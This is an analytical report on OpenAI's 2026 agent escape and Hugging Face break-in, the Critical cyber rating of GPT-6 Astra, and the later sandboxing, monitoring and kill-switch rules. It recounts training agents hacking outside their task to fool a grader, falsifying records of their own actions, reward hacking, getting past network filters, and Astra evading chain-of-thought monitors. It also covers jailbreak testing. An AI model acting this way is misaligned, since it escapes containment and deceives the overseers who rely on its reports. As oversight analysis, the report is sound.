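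The definition of Critical describes what a model can do, while this attack took hundreds of agents with unusually large computing budgets. I don't think this is a strong argument against a Critical rating, because anyone who has a model can run many copies of it.

 OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on 25 July, so in practice the model got the halt without the rating.

OpenAI promised to review the incident under its framework. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review, and on 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would take the results to the committee and the advisory group. In August it confirmed that its investigation and fixes had gone through its safety governance processes. It did not publish a rating for the research model or say whether it had complied with the framework before the escape.

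### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

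OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any attempts at concealment. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

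The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had responded. The public account of those failures therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The investigators could examine only some questions. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

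The trouble began with tasks that could not be solved as intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

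This changes OpenAI's first account, in which the models were only looking for solutions to the test. It also means the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include the check and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. About 7% of the agents falsified some of the records of their own actions, in small experiments aimed at the scorer. There was little sign of agents trying to deceive people.

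Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Some of these findings are firmer than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mostly from a simple text search for the message board's name. The figure of 700 and the findings about the agents' motives come from labels assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not have time to check the motives in detail. They ran the model using about $400,000 of free credits. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also highlights the investigation's dependence on AI.

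METR acknowledges the problems this caused. Sol once missed a large amount of data, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule this out. The alternative was for three people to read about 1,300 transcripts in six days, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long.

### The dispute over independence

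METR and Redwood were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning directly more than a hundred times, and OpenAI limited them to thirty quotations in the published version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marks a redaction.

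Critics replied that nobody in another industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it. They also argued that the investigators had a reason to be gentle because they rely on OpenAI for future access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

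METR concedes part of this in a footnote. The investigators knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

The findings are some evidence that OpenAI's control did not cripple the investigation, since they embarrass the company and correct its original explanation. The investigators also pushed successfully for more data. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, and they warned OpenAI that these seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and gave them a much fuller set. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified records only after they received this set.

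But OpenAI could have refused, and the investigators would then have had to publish what they had. They also could not widen the scope. CrowdStrike, the security company that helped check OpenAI's technical findings, was working for OpenAI's side, so no outsider with freedom comparable to the investigators' has examined the safeguards or the response.

One of the questions left out was whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Nine days after the two reports, two researchers with no access to OpenAI provided part of the answer. Searching the open web, they had found more than 15,000 edits to a German-language programming site, where OpenAI agents had been sharing ways to cheat on their tasks since May. According to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, OpenAI had known about this for weeks and had not disclosed it.

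## Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face break-in when it concluded, on the evening of 6 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. It announced this the next day. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its initial conclusion.

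A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help (the zero-day condition) or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal (the whole-attack condition).

### Precautions before the rating

OpenAI began to act while it was still unsure. On 7 August, it wrote that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It was also adding protections for the model's weights, including encryption, and had extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

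This was narrower than the halt the framework requires for Critical models, because work that met the requirements could continue. The framework's halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already specified them by the time it confirmed the rating, and four days before the confirmation it had restarted a large training run it had been holding back, so the mandatory halt had almost no practical effect. If OpenAI had made the same finding on 7 August, it would have had to stop all development of Astra, at least briefly.

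### Known flaws and new ones

Astra's ExploitBench score got the most attention of its results, but it is the weakest evidence for the rating. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the official fix, and has to build a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

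A model that can exploit a flaw someone has described to it may still be unable to find one. The score may also exaggerate Astra's skill with known flaws, because its training data probably included material about some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but still earned full marks by exploiting a different published flaw from memory.

OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. Contamination doesn't explain the whole drop from 100%, because the two scores measure different things. ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and gives partial credit, while the 31.5% appears to be an average over repeated attempts, since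 31.5% of 20 flaws is not a whole number.

During this test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its attacks, although the task was about already public flaws. This counts towards the zero-day condition, but only for one piece of software.

### Attacks on a browser and an operating system

To get stronger evidence, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into two widely used, hardened targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, using previously unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task.

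Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI has not named either product, because some users may not have installed the fixes yet.

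Astra did this without human help, apart from the instruction to switch to the public release. It is less clear whether Astra met the zero-day condition's requirement of "many" targets, since OpenAI's experts describe only two.

The only outside test of Astra's hacking ability in the system card came from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Irregular's results give some support to the claim that Astra can exploit "many" systems, but raise a doubt about whether it can exploit "hardened" ones. Astra found and used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

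OpenAI does not explain how this fits with its own experts' results. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have needed the long runs and many subagents that OpenAI gave it. Either way, someone reading the zero-day condition strictly could have rated Astra High. To its credit, OpenAI chose the rating that required more of it.

The table shows the remaining tests. All the figures are from the system card except Astra's ExploitGym score, which comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

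| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bearing on the Critical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% | Zero-day condition, but only the finding half |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 42.4% | 30.3% | Zero-day condition, but only the exploiting half |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% | Indirect: a skill that attackers need |
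| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Zero-day condition, since all but one of the flaws were unknown |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Zero-day condition |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long, multi-step attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Whole-attack condition |

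### Evidence of whole attacks

In September, there was much less evidence that Astra met the whole-attack condition. Irregular's multi-step scenarios came closest to testing it. The browser test began from a general goal, but breaking into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. This did not affect the rating, because meeting either condition is enough for a Critical rating.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published better evidence on 1 December. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in, so a model had to find its own. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

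GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

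The result supports both OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and its threshold between High and Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded on this test, while Astra succeeded in every run it was able to finish. But AISI published the result three months after the public got access to Astra.

### Two routes to severe harm

OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover two pathways to harm, during development and after release. The first is misuse. OpenAI's worst cases are a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Such an operation can be hard to spot because an attacker could split it into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.

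In the other pathway, a model could act on its own initiative to gain unauthorized access, bypass security controls or attack someone else's live system, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. OpenAI stresses that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, although a model from the same family took part in the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment to guard against this second danger. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. AISI's pre-release results were less reassuring. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

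The backup is a chain-of-thought monitor that runs alongside the agent and can stop a task, but a harmful action may be complete before it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better behaved. That judgment may be right, but it makes safety depend more on the alignment tests, with a weaker backup if those tests are wrong.

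### Refusals, filters and bans

Most of the work on misuse went into making Astra refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison is biased in Astra's favor, because OpenAI had other models write these prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the score is at least some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. But Astra scored lowest on cybersecurity out of the five categories in this set. It refused 98.2% of the most severe biology requests, although its biology rating is only High.

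A failure rate of 8.5% is about one prompt in twelve. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, although real attempts are not independent and the test excluded OpenAI's other protections.

A second layer of safeguards monitors the conversation. One set of classifiers looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. Separately, one filter picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and another checks the replies in more detail. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can make the model refuse most requests with both offensive and defensive uses, and in serious cases suspend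 or ban the user.

OpenAI tested the layers together. Its automated searches used at least 200,000 GPU-hours and found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much skill the model keeps while giving it. A narrower jailbreak might not have counted. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may be why they succeeded and the outside companies did not.

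### Stronger abilities for vetted users

OpenAI also kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary users. Android Central reported that at launch the model was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, and would not create exploits. OpenAI first opened advanced work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted organisations and individuals through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

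The Daybreak Blue version of Astra will help with far more security work than the standard version. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 92% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 2.4% for the standard version. For simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run on their own systems, it completed 76.9%, compared with 7.4%. Some limits remain even for vetted users, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking.

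The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on OpenAI knowing who its users are. A criminal who took over a vetted account would get most of the help that the refusals are meant to block. OpenAI lists this threat, and individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate work by companies and agencies trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It also warned that the monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

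### Who judged that it was safe enough

The rating clearly changed what OpenAI did. The company paused work, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back features that paying customers wanted. The July incident would have led to some of this anyway, and OpenAI says it tightened its controls first because of the incident and then again because Astra might be Critical. The protections against misuse are easier to attribute to the rating, since the July incident involved no malicious user.

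OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, and decided what would count as adequate protection. The decision followed the framework's usual process, from an internal Safeguards Report through the Safety Advisory Group to OpenAI's leaders. The public has only a summary of the report, which gives no minimum that the safeguards had to reach, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have held Astra back if the model had refused 80% of the jailbreaks instead of 91.5%.

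The timing of the release is also uncomfortable. On 1 September, two days before releasing the model, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but said in the same post that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way.

Outsiders examined parts of the case. Besides Irregular and the four red-teaming companies, they included AISI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which tested how Astra behaved, and the nonprofit SecureBio, which tested its biology skills. Apollo had only three days, and AISI wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of how well Astra can be monitored. The system card does not report that anyone outside OpenAI judged whether all the safeguards together were good enough for release.

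OpenAI's rating of Astra holds up well. The company chose the higher level when its evidence was debatable, and AISI's later tests support that choice. The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, which allowed OpenAI to release the model, is much harder to check.

### Later models

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and rated both High for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group recommended that rating after automated tests. GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in those tests, and Luna did worse. A week later, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots, which run on Astra and have their own cloud computers.

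The next generation followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, a level the September model had not reached.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as its model for everyday work. Eleven weeks after OpenAI first rated a model Critical, the rating also applied to its everyday model. The framework has no level above Critical, so future models will not cross another cybersecurity threshold, however much better they become at hacking. Any stronger protection will depend on what OpenAI considers sufficient at each release.

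## OpenAI's new rules for isolating and monitoring training

Astra's safety depends partly on a monitor that can stop the model when it misbehaves. Since some of its models escaped in July 2026, OpenAI has been rebuilding its monitoring and the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. It announced the first new rules on 18 August and added more in September, October and November. Nearly all of them are in blog posts, and some describe goals that OpenAI had not yet met.

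### Stronger sandboxes and networks

OpenAI's August rules require a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model. They also require one for software that processes a model's output, if that output could be used to take control of the software. An automatic grader that opens an agent's files would be one example.

OpenAI also put more barriers between its riskier jobs and the internet. In July, agents got online through a single shared service. Under the new design, taking over one job or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

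A second barrier can make it much less likely that any agent gets through. Suppose 700 agents try independently, each with a 1% chance of getting through any one barrier. At least one will almost certainly get through a single barrier, but the chance that any of them gets through two is only about 7%. This assumes that the barriers share no weaknesses. If both depend on the same faulty software, an agent that can get through the first can probably get through the second. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July, would also be more likely to get through both.

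To keep the barriers strong, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permissions that accounts held all the time. It was also improving its security logs. In August it was still building a system in which its own models would continuously attack the barriers, so that staff would find weaknesses before a model in training did.

The strictest rules apply to all work with Astra or with OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and to any other cyber-related job. Many jobs did not meet these rules at first. OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements. It was keeping a significant number of Astra jobs paused until it could move them to the new environments, and it moved safety and alignment research first.

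### Monitoring every token

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each session only after it had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Staff can learn from such a review that something went wrong, but too late to stop it.

The system OpenAI described in August monitors the model while it runs, starting with activation classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When a classifier flags something, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and difficult cases go on to investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

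The stages reduce the compute needed for monitoring, because the most compute-intensive investigators see only a small part of what the model does. OpenAI still estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference is running a model to produce output). If a job needs 1,000 chips to run the model, monitoring it takes the equivalent of about 200 more. The percentage increase in total training compute is smaller, because training also uses compute to update the model. The 20% figure varies a lot between jobs.

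OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. The rule does not depend on a High or Critical rating, so it can cover a new model during the tests that will determine its rating.

An investigator never sees a case that the classifiers fail to flag. The August post gives no error rates for any stage, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much misbehaviour the classifiers miss.

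### How long an agent could keep going

In August, OpenAI set itself two time limits for responding to worrying activity. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

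Together, the limits allow an hour from when the system detects the activity, which may be some time after it began. If the classifiers took 20 minutes to detect it, the agent could run for 80 minutes within both limits, and shutting down the job may take further time. If they never detected it, the agent could run until the job ended.

A one-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents had been back online for about three days before they got in. Astra's browser attack in OpenAI's tests also took far longer than an hour. But an hour is too slow for harm an agent can do in one step, such as sending out a password, because pausing the agent afterwards does not undo it.

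The delay matters more when large groups of agents are working. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Even if each agent worked no faster than a person, the group would do 10,000 hours of work in an hour, which is about five years of full-time work for one person.

The rule about false alarms is better than the rest of the August system. In June, on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to show that nothing was wrong, not just where the activity came from. The rule helps only if the system gives the alert its highest priority, because OpenAI did not promise a pause for lower-priority alerts.

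### The first pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August. In the meantime, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs to study the models' behaviour and check that the safeguards worked.

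Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its AI development over safety. The article links the pause to the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models, although OpenAI had not yet confirmed that rating for Astra. Because OpenAI paused early, it could choose what to pause and for how long.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the pause covered only one kind of training on one group of models. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not say how much of its training had stopped. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but it did not publish a test that the run had to pass first.

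OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its own post, where OpenAI names the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent and says it stopped jobs right after the incident.

### A failed stop in September

A real incident tested the new system on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. The gap was in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

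*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timing from OpenAI's incident report. The alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The monitoring worked well, raising the alert in 12 minutes, which is well within the first limit even counting from the agent's first contact with the chatbot. The response was much worse. Staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false, but they took five times as long, so the agent had about 2 hours and 42 minutes in all.

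The isolation also failed in the way the August design was supposed to prevent, because one misconfigured service was enough to allow a limited internet connection. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers. This suggests that the route had lacked a proper second barrier.

OpenAI abandoned the model it had been training and paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, a much broader halt than the one in the summer. 日本時事新聞 dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents involving its agents. If Condon is right, the full halt lasted less than a week.

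OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Once more, only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the condition for resuming.

### A safety case before each training run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should show before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines borrow the idea of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

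卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The team that wants to train the model writes the case, covering how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Another colleague looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and research heads or vice-presidents, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

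The case can also fail after training has started. OpenAI should have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a new security flaw that undermines the case. It should also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators can work out what happened. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should have enough access to check the case.

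On paper, the veto is a much stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and it comes before the risky work begins. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a chief scientist might find it hard to keep blocking a run the company badly wanted. OpenAI tries to counter this pressure by holding the leaders of each run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This would not have helped in the incident eight days earlier, when someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes but the agent continued for hours. Pausing the run until staff had cleared the alert would have been safer.

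The hardest part of a safety case is the evidence, because a more capable model may do things that no earlier model did, and evidence from past runs may not apply to it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can test a part thousands of times and expect the next one to behave in much the same way. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

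### Training offline

By October, OpenAI had moved from filtering its models' internet access to training them offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls this building "an offline world". 日本時事新聞 lists three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the physical computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

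OpenAI had its strongest models attack this setup. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. This communication resembles the message board that agents created in July. It is much better for a red team to find such weaknesses than for a model in training to find them, but OpenAI cannot be sure from such a search that it has found them all. The next model may also be better at finding them than the models OpenAI used.

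In its November document on managing risk, OpenAI argued that training frontier models offline is the responsible approach. It said controls should be stricter during research because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers can, and the models take a huge number of actions that no person checks one by one. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at this stage.

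### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

The failed stop in September showed that detecting a problem is of limited use without a reliable way to end the job. In response, OpenAI announced on 9 November a central system that tracks every job running a model in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

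凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. When the monitoring system finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. A job has to request each new piece of output from the servers that run the model, and those servers first check whether it still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, they refuse the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

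This design works even if the researcher who wrote the training program forgot to include a way to stop it. If Control Room crashes, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again, so an agent could not escape control by disabling it. In November, OpenAI was still extending this protection to its other research.

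The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice the problem or decide to act. If monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, OpenAI's system now stops the job and pages the security team without waiting for a person to decide. With a 12-minute delay before the alarm, as in September, the agent would have been online for less than 13 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes. But OpenAI had also expected an automatic stop in September, and the new one has not yet been shown to work in a real incident.

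Stopping the model's output may not stop a program that an agent has already launched, unless something also closes the sandbox. Control Room's permission checks would not apply to stolen weights running on someone else's computers. Stan reports a similar doubt about "kill switches" in general, because a company may not control all the data centres where its models run. That is less of a problem for research jobs, which OpenAI runs through its own system, than for models in wide public use. OpenAI says it has separate ways to take its public models offline.

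### Models that are harder to monitor

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the same monitoring system gives less assurance with the newer model.

OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model without that control will find it hard to hide a plan. This argument weakens as models get better at controlling what they write. On 26 August, OpenAI promised to put significantly more computing power into monitoring written reasoning, but this is little help if the reasoning no longer mentions the plan.

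The activation classifiers may help, because they examine the model's internal activity rather than what it writes. But they only give the first warning. An investigator that then reads innocent-looking reasoning might wrongly dismiss the warning, although it would still have the record of the agent's actions.

A decline in monitoring matters most once staff start using a model for ordinary work. Isolation provides a second defence during training, but during internal use the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk and tests how easy a model is to monitor beforehand. OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models, particularly for attempts to send out confidential data.

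In late November, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on shared safety checks, the first of which would measure how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say what result would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Without a pass mark, a developer could find that each model is harder to monitor than the last and still release all of them.

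### Which rules are firm

By early December 2026, OpenAI's measures had very different standing.

| Measure | Where OpenAI wrote it down | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development for Critical models | Preparedness Framework | Requirement, with no technical standard |
| Monitoring of frontier models in research | August post, widened in November | In force |
| An alert within 30 minutes, then a pause within 30 more | August post | Targets; OpenAI missed the second in September |
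| Offline training behind three barriers | October and November posts | In force |
| Automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | November post | In force, after an earlier automatic stop failed |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | Control Room post | In force for frontier research; an immediate stop is the target |
| Safety case, dissent report and individual vetoes | September guidelines | OpenAI was still introducing them in September |

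The claim that these rules are in force relies on OpenAI's own description. The September incident is a reason for caution, because OpenAI also believed then that its training run would stop automatically.

Only the first row comes from the framework. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework's current version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treated this as an admission that the framework was outdated. OpenAI also has a legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, but applies its risk process to released models, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight, so it does not fill the gap.

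The blog posts are far more specific than either framework. OpenAI has already tightened some of the rules in them and could loosen them just as easily. The Preparedness Framework has a procedure for amendments, but OpenAI has published no procedure for lengthening the 30-minute limits or dropping the vetoes.

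## Alignment work during training and before internal use

Alignment training is meant to make a model less likely to misbehave, while isolation and monitoring limit the damage when it does. OpenAI worked on Astra's alignment at several points before release and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wide use inside the company.

### Where the work enters

The earliest point is pre-training. OpenAI lists changes to the composition of Astra's pre-training data among its alignment improvements, but it doesn't describe them.

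Reinforcement learning comes next. A grader (a program or another model) scores each of the model's attempts. If the grader gives full marks to an answer the model obtained by cheating, training rewards the cheating. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improvement to "more careful and consistent grading". It also trained Astra on many examples that apply its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, to realistic situations.

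The last check before staff get the model is a blocking evaluation, which the model must pass before wider internal use. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI required Astra models to pass new alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before making them broadly available to staff as coding agents. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model like Astra, but it doesn't prescribe these evaluations, which OpenAI chose itself. The system card doesn't give a pass mark for them.

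A company that checks alignment only before release may not find a problem until staff have spent months giving the model access to code and passwords. It may also never check models it does not plan to release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not planned for release, so a pre-release test would not have caught it.

### What training rewarded before July

After the break-in, OpenAI used its monitors to review the training records. In a run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package got the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

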